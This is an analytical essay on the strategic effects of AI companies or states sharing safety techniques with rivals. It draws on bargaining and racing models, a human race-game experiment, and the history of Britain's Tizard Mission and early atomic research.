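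Unlike territory, a safety method is still available to Alder after Alder gives it away, so sharing hurts Alder only by changing Birch's position. Still, Fearon suggests that his reasoning may apply to companies. If rival firms bargain over market shares by threatening a price war, and a larger share makes a price war easier to win, a firm that gives up customers will face further demands.

For AI, the answer therefore depends largely on how much power a small technical improvement brings. If it brings little, a laggard that receives one safety method can ask for only slightly more next time. But if a slight lead in AI could decide a military conflict, giving away even a modest technique might start a long series of concessions. It is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

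### Promises that a stronger rival would break

Fearon found that bargaining can fail if power changes in a jump. Suppose a river protects state 2, and state 1 is strong enough to prefer war to the present border. A strip of land on state 2's bank might satisfy state 1 for now, but it would also let state 1 easily conquer the rest. State 1 would like to promise to stop there, but state 2 doesn't believe it because state 1 will have a strong incentive to ask for more once it has crossed the river. So they fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

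This is a commitment problem. A deal that both sides want fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it once its position has improved. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism connects several causes of war, including attacks on a rival that is growing stronger. He derived a condition under which bargaining breaks down:

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

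$B$ is the value of everything the two sides have to divide, now and in future. $M_1$ and $M_2$ are what each side could get by using force at a given time, and side 1 is growing stronger. The left-hand side of the inequality is how much side 1's power rises from one round to the next. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, the total the two sides would gain by not fighting.

Side 2 is stronger for now, so side 1 has to promise it future payments to prevent a fight. But side 1 will never hand over so much that it would do better by fighting. If side 1's power is about to rise sharply, it can credibly promise little. Side 2 then does better to use its own power while it still has it.

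For example, suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what the two states are fighting over, and both care almost as much about the future as about the present. Powell's condition then holds if the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by more than 25 percentage points.

Powell also corrected Fearon's result that even a tiny jump in power can cause a war if the states are patient enough. He pointed out that this happens because the loss from war in Fearon's model is a fixed amount, which becomes trivial next to the value of a long future. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, only a large jump is sure to cause one. This makes small transfers between rivals look less dangerous than in Fearon's model.

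The same reasoning applies if Birch promises to admit outside inspectors for five years in exchange for Alder's method. A court could enforce that promise if both companies are American, but perhaps not if Birch is Chinese or if the two sides are governments.

Birch may still keep the promise if it would lose more by breaking off cooperation than it gained from the method. In the example of the testing service, the gift raises Birch's outside option by $10 million a year, but the deal earns the two companies $40 million more than they would earn separately. Birch would still want the deal, though on better terms.

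Alder can reduce the danger by sharing its help in stages, so that no single step changes the balance very much. Repeated exchange also gives Birch a reason to keep its side of the deal. But a method is harder to divide than territory, because once Birch understands the main idea, it may be able to work out the remaining details itself, leaving Alder with little to offer. Fearon found a similar problem in bargains over things that cannot be divided finely, where a state that cares enough about the future may fight rather than make even the smallest concession available. Alder would therefore find it easier to trade monthly access to a monitoring tool than a written method.

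### Does it matter if the rival gains more?

In the last row of the table above, Alder's share is the same as it was before the gift, while Birch's has risen from 40 to 46 million dollars. The gift has cost Alder no income, but it leaves Alder worse off if Alder also cares about staying ahead of Birch.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this second attitude in a formula in 1988:

$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

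$U$ is how satisfied a state is with an outcome, $V$ is its own payoff, $W$ is its rival's, and $k$ measures how much it cares about the gap between the two payoffs. If $k$ is 0.5, the gift lowers Alder's satisfaction from 70 to 67, although Alder's own payoff has not changed.

Grieco was defending realism, the view that states worry about relative gains because no world government protects them. Open University course material gives the example of the United States and China, either of which might give up economic growth that would benefit both, or turn down a trade deal because of what it would do for the other's security.

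Tucker's *Partners and rivals* (1991) applies similar reasoning to technology. It models collaboration between potential competitors, such as companies, where the stronger partner weighs the direct benefits of working together against the harm it suffers if the weaker partner catches up. A leader like Alder may therefore refuse a profitable exchange because it narrows the gap.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern about the gap to the constraints they face rather than to a basic desire to come out ahead. On this view, the weight $k$ can change. A government might worry a great deal about a rival's gains when the rival could use them in an attack, and very little otherwise. It would then object more to sharing a technique for controlling cyberattack agents than to sharing a way to stop chatbots from flattering their users.

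Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that relative gains are a serious obstacle to cooperation mainly when there are only two competitors, and matter much less when there are more. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Alder gives its rival Birch a safety technique that earns Birch 10 million dollars and, by making accidents rarer, earns Alder 4 million. Alder judges the result by comparing its own gain with its rivals' average gain.

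| Situation | Alder's gain | Average gain of its rivals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch is the only rival | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| Five rivals, and the other four gain nothing | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Five rivals, and the other four also gain 4 each from fewer accidents | 4 | 5.2 | −1.2 |
| Five rivals, and Alder publishes the method so that each gains 10 | 4 | 10 | −6 |

If Alder has five rivals and privately gives a technique to Birch, it falls behind Birch but gains on the other four, so its overall position can improve. This advantage is weaker for safety research than for ordinary trade, because companies outside the deal also benefit when accidents become rarer. Alder loses this advantage if it publishes the method, no matter how many rivals it has.

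In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case. He thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons why states care about relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of the number of states did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed.

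James Mosher later raised an objection in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003). He argued that states compare percentage gains rather than absolute ones, and that the number of states now grows when an existing state breaks up. Under these assumptions, relative gains can still hinder cooperation as the number of states rises. Comparing percentages makes a gift to a rival that is behind look like a bigger concession. In the bargaining example, Birch's outside option rises by 50 per cent, from 20 to 30 million dollars, while Alder's rises by only 10 per cent.

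Snidal's argument still gives some reason to expect sharing to be easier among several American companies than between the United States and China. Each company has several close competitors, while the two governments mostly compare themselves with each other. Snidal accepts that relative gains may affect cooperation when a few states matter most.

### How the recipient can lose leverage

A transfer can also weaken the recipient. Suppose Alder gives Birch free use of a monitoring tool that runs on Alder's computers, and Birch closes its own monitoring team to save money. If Alder later withdrew the tool, Birch would have to stop selling some products while it rebuilt the team, so Birch's outside option falls from 20 to 12 million dollars a year. In the Nash solution, with the other figures unchanged, Alder's share of the testing deal rises from 60 to 64 million.

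Birch can protect itself by keeping its team, which costs money, or by insisting on a copy of the code, which removes the control that may have made Alder willing to share. The control that protects the giver can therefore increase the recipient's risk.

Birch may also fear that the code contains a hidden flaw. If it sees a one in ten chance of a flaw that would cost it 50 million dollars, the expected loss is 5 million, which cancels half of a 10 million dollar benefit even if Alder is honest. A hostile government would have more reason to plant a flaw than a commercial competitor, so distrust probably reduces the value of gifts between states more than between companies. Birch could check the code, but it would need experts at least as skilled as the people who might have hidden something in it.

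Asking for help can also weaken a company's bargaining position. Suppose Alder believes that Birch could earn 30 million dollars a year without a deal. When Birch asks how to stop its model from misleading users, Alder realises that the true figure is only 20 million. Alder had been ready to settle for 55 million and now expects 60 million.

One advantage of this exposure is that talks are less likely to break down. Powell describes how a state that does not know its opponent's strength must choose between a generous offer, which the opponent will probably accept, and a smaller one, which carries a greater risk of war. The less each side has to guess, the less often it makes an offer the other cannot accept. Birch therefore gets worse terms but has a better chance of reaching an agreement.

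### How long does an advantage last?

Birch might have found Alder's method without help, in which case sharing it only saves Birch the time it would have needed to find it. Suppose sharing the method costs Alder 20 million dollars a year in lost business but saves it 5 million a year in accident costs. Alder then loses a net 15 million every year if Birch would never have found the method, but only 7.5 million in total if Birch would have found it after six months.

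A short lead reduces both the cost and the benefit of sharing. In this example the lost business is four times the savings however long the lead lasts, so a short lead does not by itself make a bad exchange good. It does mean that both sides should be less willing to argue about the exchange, because less money is at stake.

A brief advantage can have a lasting effect if the parties negotiate a long contract while it exists. Suppose Alder and Birch sign a five-year contract for their testing service just after Alder has given the method away. Giving it away lowers Alder's share by 5 million dollars a year, so Alder loses 25 million over the contract, even though Birch would have found the method six months later. If the talks had started a year later, the gift would not have changed the terms. An owner whose lead will soon disappear has a reason to trade it quickly. Britain failed to do this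 with its early lead in atomic research, which was losing value.

Estimates of a lead in AI, such as Chris Meserole's four to six months for the United States, are usually for whole models rather than individual techniques. If a foreign developer took equally long to find a particular safety method, withholding it would gain the United States at most about six months.

That is a reasonable guess for problems that shrink as models become more capable, such as repeating common misconceptions. Sycophancy does not shrink this way, so a laggard could match the leader's models and still lack a solution. The research that would most improve a rival's safety may therefore also keep its bargaining value longest.

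A rival can also catch up on a technique much faster than on models. A university group might publish the same idea next month, or an engineer might move from one company to the other. Tacit knowledge slows this down, because a rival may know the method and still need months of practice to use it well. We therefore can't use an estimate of the gap between models to determine how long a particular method will remain exclusive.

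### When a few months could decide the outcome

RAND points out that a six-month lead would matter more if AI greatly sped up AI research. If two developers follow the same path six months apart, the gap between them equals the progress the leader makes in six months. If research becomes four times as fast, a six-month lead grows to what used to be two years of progress.

The leader might then gain a lasting advantage, such as control of a market or a military lead that the laggard cannot undo. In Fearon's terms, a small difference in resources would have a large effect on power. Powell's analysis also implies that a laggard expecting to become much weaker may act while it still can, perhaps by sabotaging the leader's data centres. It would have less reason to do so if the leader could credibly promise to share the benefits later, but a large and rapid shift in power makes such a promise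 hard to believe.

This is a good argument against giving a rival anything that would speed up its research. It is a weaker argument against sharing safety work, because much of that work would not speed up research. An agreed definition of an AI incident, for example, will not help Birch automate its laboratory. But a monitor that lets Birch run thousands of research agents unsupervised might help a great deal, so Alder would have good reason to withhold it.

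Faster progress also makes it more dangerous to withhold a method that prevents accidents. If Birch takes six months to find its own method and releases one new model in that time, only that model will lack such a method. If it releases four much more capable models in that time, a serious accident is more likely and could do more damage.

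## Can sharing safety knowledge make a race more dangerous?

Sharing safety knowledge can make a race more dangerous if the recipient responds by taking more risks. Suppose Alder gives Birch a method that makes each of Birch's releases less likely to cause an accident. If Birch keeps to its old schedule, accidents become rarer. But Birch may release more models, release them sooner or give them riskier work.

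Economists and political scientists study this problem with models of a race in which taking more care means moving more slowly. A developer that tests an AI system for another month makes it safer but gives its rival a month to get ahead. States face similar choices with weapons. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of President Eisenhower, who authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This allowed a faster defence, but Eisenhower knew it also raised the risk of an unintended nuclear war.

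### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protective measure has made each risky act less dangerous. If each deployment of a model has the same independent probability $p$ of causing a serious accident, the probability of at least one accident in $n$ deployments is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose Birch plans four deployments this year, each with a 2 per cent risk. The total risk is about 7.8 per cent. Alder then shares a technique that halves the risk of each deployment.

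| Deployments | Risk of each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4, without the technique | 2% | 7.8% |
| 4, with the technique | 1% | 3.9% |
| 6, with the technique | 1% | 5.9% |
| 8, with the technique | 1% | 7.7% |
| 10, with the technique | 1% | 9.6% |

If Birch now deploys six models, it gives up part of the safety benefit. At ten deployments, the total risk is higher than before Alder shared anything. Halving the risk of each deployment therefore lowers the total risk only if Birch deploys fewer than about twice as many models as before.

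Birch might still be happy with ten deployments because it earns money from each. Alder bears part of the harm from an accident at Birch but gets little of that income, so it has more reason to regret the gift.

Risk compensation differs from moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear the harm. Birch might deploy more even if it had to pay for every accident itself. People similarly feared that coded locks on nuclear weapons would encourage riskier nuclear postures.

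### Why a leader cuts corners in a close race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner avoids a disaster equals its safety level.

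A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, the payoff is $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind losing when enmity is 0, but considers it as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a more general model and recovered this one as a limiting case. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is:

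$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the capability gap. Suppose Alder leads Birch by 0.3 and enmity is 0.6. Alder then chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

Alder cannot safely choose a level above 0.5, because Birch would then find it worth the risk to undercut Alder and win. When Alder's level is 0.5, Birch can win only by choosing a level below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20 per cent chance of a payoff of 1. If Birch loses, it has a 50 per cent chance of a payoff of 0.4, worth 0.2 on average, so it has nothing to gain by undercutting Alder.

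Now suppose Alder shares a safety technique with a large capability externality, which halves the gap to 0.15. The smaller gap leaves Alder less room to be careful, so its safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. Birch does not deploy anything in this example.

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can also increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger rises when the teams know more about each other. These conclusions depend on strong assumptions, including that the team with the highest score always wins and that only the winner deploys its AI.

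### When a laggard deploys before the technology is safe

Stafford and colleagues modeled a race in which the laggard can also deploy the technology. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each starts at a low level of knowledge and has a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. At the highest of the three levels, a state can deploy the technology without risk.

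A single round with invented figures shows why a laggard might deploy now rather than wait. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 per cent chance of failing harmlessly and then losing. Its payoff is 0 for winning, $-\eta$ for losing and $-1$ for a disaster. Waiting therefore has a payoff of $-\eta$, while deploying has an expected payoff of $-(0.1 + 0.6\eta)$. The leader then shares a technique that turns half of the possible disasters into harmless failures.

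| Enmity | Disaster risk if the laggard deploys | Cost of waiting | Average cost of deploying | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, before sharing | 10% | 0.20 | 0.22 | Wait |
| 0.2, after sharing | 5% | 0.20 | 0.18 | Deploy |
| 0.5, before sharing | 10% | 0.50 | 0.40 | Deploy |
| 0.5, after sharing | 5% | 0.50 | 0.375 | Deploy |

When enmity is low, the laggard deploys only if the leader shares its safety knowledge, so sharing raises the risk from the laggard from zero to 5 per cent. But the laggard would deploy anyway when enmity is high, so sharing halves the risk. Sharing safety knowledge can therefore do more good when enmity is high.

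Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern in their full model. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17 per cent. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can hold back until it catches up. Above about 20 per cent, both states can wait while one is ahead, and if they draw level, they deploy only weaker versions. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore remove their reasons for caution and make a disaster more likely. A much larger reduction would make the race safer, even with both states deploying their most powerful versions.

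They also found that a laggard is most dangerous when it badly wants to win and has a reasonable chance despite its inferior technology. Its recklessness can also push the leader to deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If such a laggard catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely, and the total risk falls. But if the laggard was too weak to compete, or enmity is only moderate, catching up gives it a reason to deploy and the risk rises.

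A safety technique that also improves capability could therefore calm a desperate rival or bring a new competitor into the race. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity, or using rewards and penalties to discourage deployment, may work better than narrowing the gap, which they do not recommend as a general policy.

They advise researchers to consider holding back a small safety improvement until it has grown into a large one. Researchers could also work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one. This advice is easier to follow when nobody is deploying the technology yet. Companies already deploy AI models widely, so a small improvement may reduce the risk from models that would be in use anyway.

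The main results held when Stafford and colleagues added more competitors or assumed that a disaster mostly harmed the state that caused it. But where conditions allowed several outcomes, they looked only at the least dangerous one. Real rivals may fail to coordinate on that outcome, which would make the race riskier than the model suggests.

### What rivals learn about each other

Sharing safety research can also affect a race by revealing how capable each side is. For example, a joint test might show Alder that Birch is much closer than Alder thought.

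Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled two states that each divide their effort between safety and performance. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a state's performance $k$ is its capability minus its safety level. But a state with lower performance can still win by luck. The probability that state 1 beats state 2 is:

$$P(1\text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)}$$

The decisiveness of the race, $m$, is how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning if $m$ is 1 and an 88 per cent chance if $m$ is 20.

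Emery-Xu and colleagues compared a race in which states know only their own capabilities with one in which they also know their rival's. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind is unlikely to catch up. But states that discover they are close cut back on safety to get ahead.

In most races the calming effect is stronger, so openness reduces the risk. The exception is a highly decisive race, where a state that is only slightly behind can win by being slightly less careful. In one simulation with high enmity, openness became more dangerous than secrecy once $m$ exceeded about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

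Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of this build-up.

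Their example of the opposite effect is the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. The launch revealed a close competitor, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. These cases illustrate the argument but don't test it, since the two races differed in many ways besides what each side knew.

Openness has another advantage if rivals want to slow down together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that can temporarily hide their latest models from each other. Under an arrangement called pacing, both firms develop AI no faster than safety research allows. If either sees the other break the arrangement, both race from then on.

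Suppose pacing means working at half speed, and a firm can hide its progress for six months. A firm that secretly races could build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. The longer firms can hide their progress, the more tempting it is to cheat.

The effect of secrecy depends on how likely a disaster is. If the risk is low, firms race even when they discover each other's progress quickly. If it is high enough, they can keep to the slower pace no matter how long that discovery takes. At intermediate levels of risk, the slower pace lasts only if the delay in discovery is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten it by letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, track their unreleased models.

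Test results can therefore make some races safer and others more dangerous. If Alder and Birch can respond to what they learn by keeping to a shared pace, each has a reason to reveal its progress. But if they are about to make one decisive push, learning that they are level may lead both to cut testing short.

### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race by pairing participants recruited online as companies developing a technology. They analysed data from 338 people.

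In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a one in five chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of game money, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices created a risk, for the winner only, of losing everything, including the payments from earlier rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

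If people compensate strongly for lower risk, those in the 60 per cent group should have chosen Unsafe more often than those in the 90 per cent group. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted a difference before collecting the data but found no significant one. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added the 10 per cent group, but being in it had no significant direct effect on behaviour from the second round onwards. The experiment provides no clear evidence of risk compensation, although people might respond differently if the risk changed during a race.

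The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. The clearest was that players copied unsafe behaviour. When an opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were about 1.8 times as high (p = 0.002), enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. This estimate applies to players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe themselves.

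The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048), which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 57 per cent. But this result was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being further behind was estimated to lower the odds of choosing Unsafe slightly.

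The finding about copying gives companies and states some reason to worry that if one rival visibly cuts corners, others will follow. But the analysis was unplanned and does not prove that one choice caused the next. The participants were individuals playing for small stakes, without boards, regulators or military advisers. Their unsafe choices endangered only their own winnings, whereas an AI accident can also hurt competitors and the public. The experiment also didn't let players share safety methods.

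AI players are not a reliable substitute for human ones. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with language models. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often sometimes responded very differently to their opponents, and some models remembered the rules well but had trouble keeping track of the race.

### When safety knowledge makes it easier to slow down

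A shared technique can also lead a laggard to take more care, because it makes safety work easier. Suppose Birch needs three months to test a model properly, and Alder's software shortens this to one month. Birch can then finish tests that it might otherwise have skipped to avoid falling further behind.

Sharing a safety technique can raise or lower the total risk, depending on what the technique changes, who already has it, whose deployments can cause a disaster, and whether the recipient would have deployed anyway.

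In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it matters who already has the technique. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that firms in this model need to sacrifice a smaller proportion of their score for safety when capabilities vary more widely. A technique that lets every team give up less capability for the same level of safety has a similar effect. The table below applies the model's rules to a technique that halves the capability a team gives up for each unit of safety. Alder leads by 0.15, and enmity is 0.6.

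| Who has the technique | Alder's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 0.25 | 75% |
| Both companies | 0.5 | 50% |
| Only Alder | 1 | 0% |

If a university publishes a technique that neither company had, the race becomes safer. But if Alder already uses the technique, sharing it with Birch raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent. Before the sharing, Birch could win only by neglecting safety so badly that it prefers to let a careful Alder win. The technique lets Birch compete at a higher level of safety, which forces Alder to be less careful.

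This result depends on only the winner deploying. In practice, both companies sell models, so an accident can also happen at the one that is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that rivals invest less in safety when the loser's actions can also cause a disaster, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. Alder's own caution may then not be enough to prevent a disaster, which gives it a stronger reason to help Birch.

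It also matters whether a technique makes risky behaviour less dangerous or helps safety research advance faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, let $g$ be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of AI development, and let $\lambda$ be the rate of disasters when AI outruns safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate $\beta$. If $\lambda$ is constant, the firms can sustain pacing only when:

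$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $(1-g)\alpha$, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm would do better to slow down even if its rival always races. The table below shows three cases with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$.

| Speed of safety research ($g$) | Disaster rate ($\lambda$) | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | Racing |
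| 0.8 | 0.45 | Pacing |

Lowering the disaster rate from 0.6 to 0.45 rules out pacing, because firms have less to fear from racing. Speeding up safety research from 0.5 to 0.8 has the opposite effect, because firms lose less growth while they wait for it. A filter that makes an untested model somewhat less harmful could therefore encourage a race, while a tool that helps researchers test models faster could discourage one.

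Safety knowledge may also keep its value as models become more capable. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. In the paper's main example, three companies race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, that chance would fall to about 54 per cent. A common limit on capability research would reduce it to about 4 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, but they show how extra safety research could help and still be a poor substitute for slowing down.

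Gan also found that companies would slow down on their own if they all published every capability discovery immediately, because none could get ahead by hurrying. This is consistent with the finding that a smaller gap makes the leader less careful, because a company with a small lead still has something to win by racing. Sharing just enough to bring a rival close could therefore be more dangerous than either secrecy or complete openness. Complete openness is also hard to achieve, because companies publish late and keep some of their research private. Gan notes that foreign rivals would also read the published findings.

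## What did Britain gain and lose by sharing its wartime inventions?

In the 1940s Britain shared radar and atomic research with the United States and sold jet engines to the Soviet Union. Britain was ahead of the recipient in at least part of each field, but it lost most of its lead within a few years. Sharing was not necessarily the cause. Both countries would probably have gained on Britain anyway, because the United States had far more money and factories and the Soviet Union was already copying German jet engines.

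### The Tizard Mission

France fell to Germany in June 1940, and German aircraft were soon bombing Britain. British scientists had several inventions that could help win the war, but British factories were too busy to produce them in large numbers. Sir Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's Aeronautical Research Committee, wanted to offer the inventions to the United States, which was neutral and had spare industrial capacity.

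The most important invention was the cavity magnetron. Radar detects objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. Early sets used long waves, which required large aerials. The magnetron was a vacuum tube that produced very short waves, called microwaves, with enough power to find distant targets, so an effective radar set could fit in a night fighter.

Tizard flew to Washington at the end of August 1940. Six colleagues followed by ship with one magnetron and a metal trunk full of documents. They also brought information about Frank Whittle's jet engine, self-sealing fuel tanks, plastic explosives and a fuse that sets off a shell when it comes close to its target.

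On 19 September the British visitors described Chain Home, the radar stations that warned Britain of air raids. They thought the Americans had nothing like it, but the US Navy had an almost identical radar. The Americans then described their own experimental radar, which used waves 10 centimetres long. They admitted they couldn't give it enough power and had reached a dead end. The British then showed them the magnetron, which generated about 10 kilowatts at that wavelength.

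Neither side could have sensibly valued Britain's inventions before this meeting, an example of Arrow's disclosure paradox. Chain Home turned out to be almost worthless to the US Navy, while the magnetron solved the problem that had stopped American researchers.

### Why Britain asked for no fixed price

Tizard believed Britain would do best to give the information away and rely on American industry to use it. Churchill and the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt disagreed at first. Brittain's *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* also mentions an early British reluctance to disclose the magnetron.

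Tizard's approach made sense because Britain had little to gain by holding out. It needed radar sets within months and could not make enough of them alone. Long negotiations would also have given the many supporters of neutrality in Congress more time to object.

Britain was willing to bargain over other things, and in the same year it negotiated with the United States over American destroyers for the Royal Navy and American bases on British territory. The State Department's *United Kingdom*, a collection of diplomatic papers from the period, treats the technical exchange as a separate arrangement. The two governments did not sign an agreement on exchanging patent rights until August 1942, according to the Foreign Office's *Interchange of Patent Rights and Information* (1946).

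Accounts differ on whether the mission was a gift or a trade. Imperial College London's *The Tizard Mission* describes Britain as sharing its secrets in return for industrial resources, while MIT News quotes a description of it as "a desperate act of trust". Both descriptions fit, because Britain expected something in return but handed over the magnetron without a promise of any particular amount of help.

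The Americans did not give Britain everything it wanted in return. Tizard's team was interested in the Norden bombsight, a device for aiming bombs from aircraft. Roosevelt apologised but refused to release it unless someone could show that Germany had something similar. Tizard took the refusal calmly and asked for the bombsight's outer dimensions, so that British bombers would have room for it if Roosevelt changed his mind.

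### What each country gained from radar

The British plans for the magnetron showed six holes in its metal block, but an X-ray of the sample given to American engineers showed eight. The engineers learned by telephone that the British manufacturer had tried several versions and had not had time to correct the drawings, so they copied the sample. With only the drawings, they would have built a different device from the one that had impressed them.

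The Bell Telephone Company made its first 30 magnetrons in October 1940 and more than a million by the end of the war. Also in October 1940, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened its Radiation Laboratory to develop microwave radar. The laboratory grew from about 30 staff to almost 4,000.

Britain benefited from this work. The Royal Air Force used an American night-fighter radar, the SCR-720, which it called the AI Mark X. Microwave radar also helped Allied aircraft find surfaced German submarines. But the worst of the bombing of Britain, in 1940 and 1941, was largely over before the new sets were in production.

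Cooperation spread to other fields. In June 1940 the US Navy had rejected a British proposal to work together on Japanese codes, but Britain kept offering its secrets without insisting on an equal return. The exchange gradually grew, which helped Britain because the Americans had broken Japan's diplomatic codes. By 1950, according to the State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information*, the two governments had agreed to exchange all classified military information as fully as practicable, except in a limited number of fields.

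Before the mission, Britain was ahead in producing powerful microwaves, while the Americans had useful expertise in receivers. By 1945 the United States had one of the largest radar programmes in the world. Britain no longer had a monopoly on the magnetron, but it could still develop radar. IEEE AESS, a society of aerospace and electronics engineers, notes that a British magnetron radar called H2S stayed in service until 1993. The Americans developed an equivalent, H2X, with a shorter wavelength.

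Without the mission, American researchers would probably have found another powerful source of microwaves eventually. Several countries had invented radar independently in the 1930s, and the Americans already knew what their 10-centimetre radar lacked. But James Phinney Baxter, the official historian of the American wartime research office, called the British device the most valuable cargo ever brought to American shores and wrote that it had sparked the whole development of microwave radar. Even if the Americans had caught up within a year or two, many people could have died because of the delay.

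The mission meets the condition in Nash's bargaining model under which a gift does not weaken the giver. It made the United States less dependent on British radar research, but it also increased what the two countries could achieve together and improved Britain's chances of surviving. Britain would have gained little from a monopoly on a device it could not produce in sufficient numbers.

### Atomic research and the American offer of 1941

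Britain found it harder to turn its early lead in atomic research into lasting cooperation. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need between 1 and 10 kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium whose atoms split easily. Other scientists had assumed that a bomb would need tons of it.

Their work led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, a group of senior scientists. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in about two years. Britain then became the first state to decide to build a bomb, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

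American scientists knew about some of this research but were slow to act on it. The Tizard Mission had explained the idea to Enrico Fermi, who was studying atomic energy for power and doubted that a bomb would work. The British also sent their papers to Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, but he locked them in a safe. In August 1941 Mark Oliphant, another Birmingham physicist, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. He told leading American scientists that they had to concentrate on a bomb, because Britain didn't have the money or workers to make one.

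Vannevar Bush, one of Roosevelt's chief science advisers, received the final MAUD report in October and took its findings to the president. Roosevelt agreed to a larger American programme, and two days later he wrote to Churchill suggesting that their countries' efforts might be "coordinated or even jointly conducted".

Churchill did not reply until December, when he said he was willing to collaborate, but the two programmes remained separate. This was probably Britain's best chance of an equal partnership, since it was still ahead and the Americans had only just decided to expand their work.

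Brown blames the hesitation on overconfidence in British science and an imperial outlook that blinded British leaders to the country's economic weakness. He also quotes a warning from Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, that whoever owned a plant for making bomb-grade uranium could "dictate terms to the rest of the world". Cherwell did not want Britain to be at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour. He was just as worried about Germany, and the Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons* quotes him as saying that it would be unforgivable to let the Germans develop the process first.

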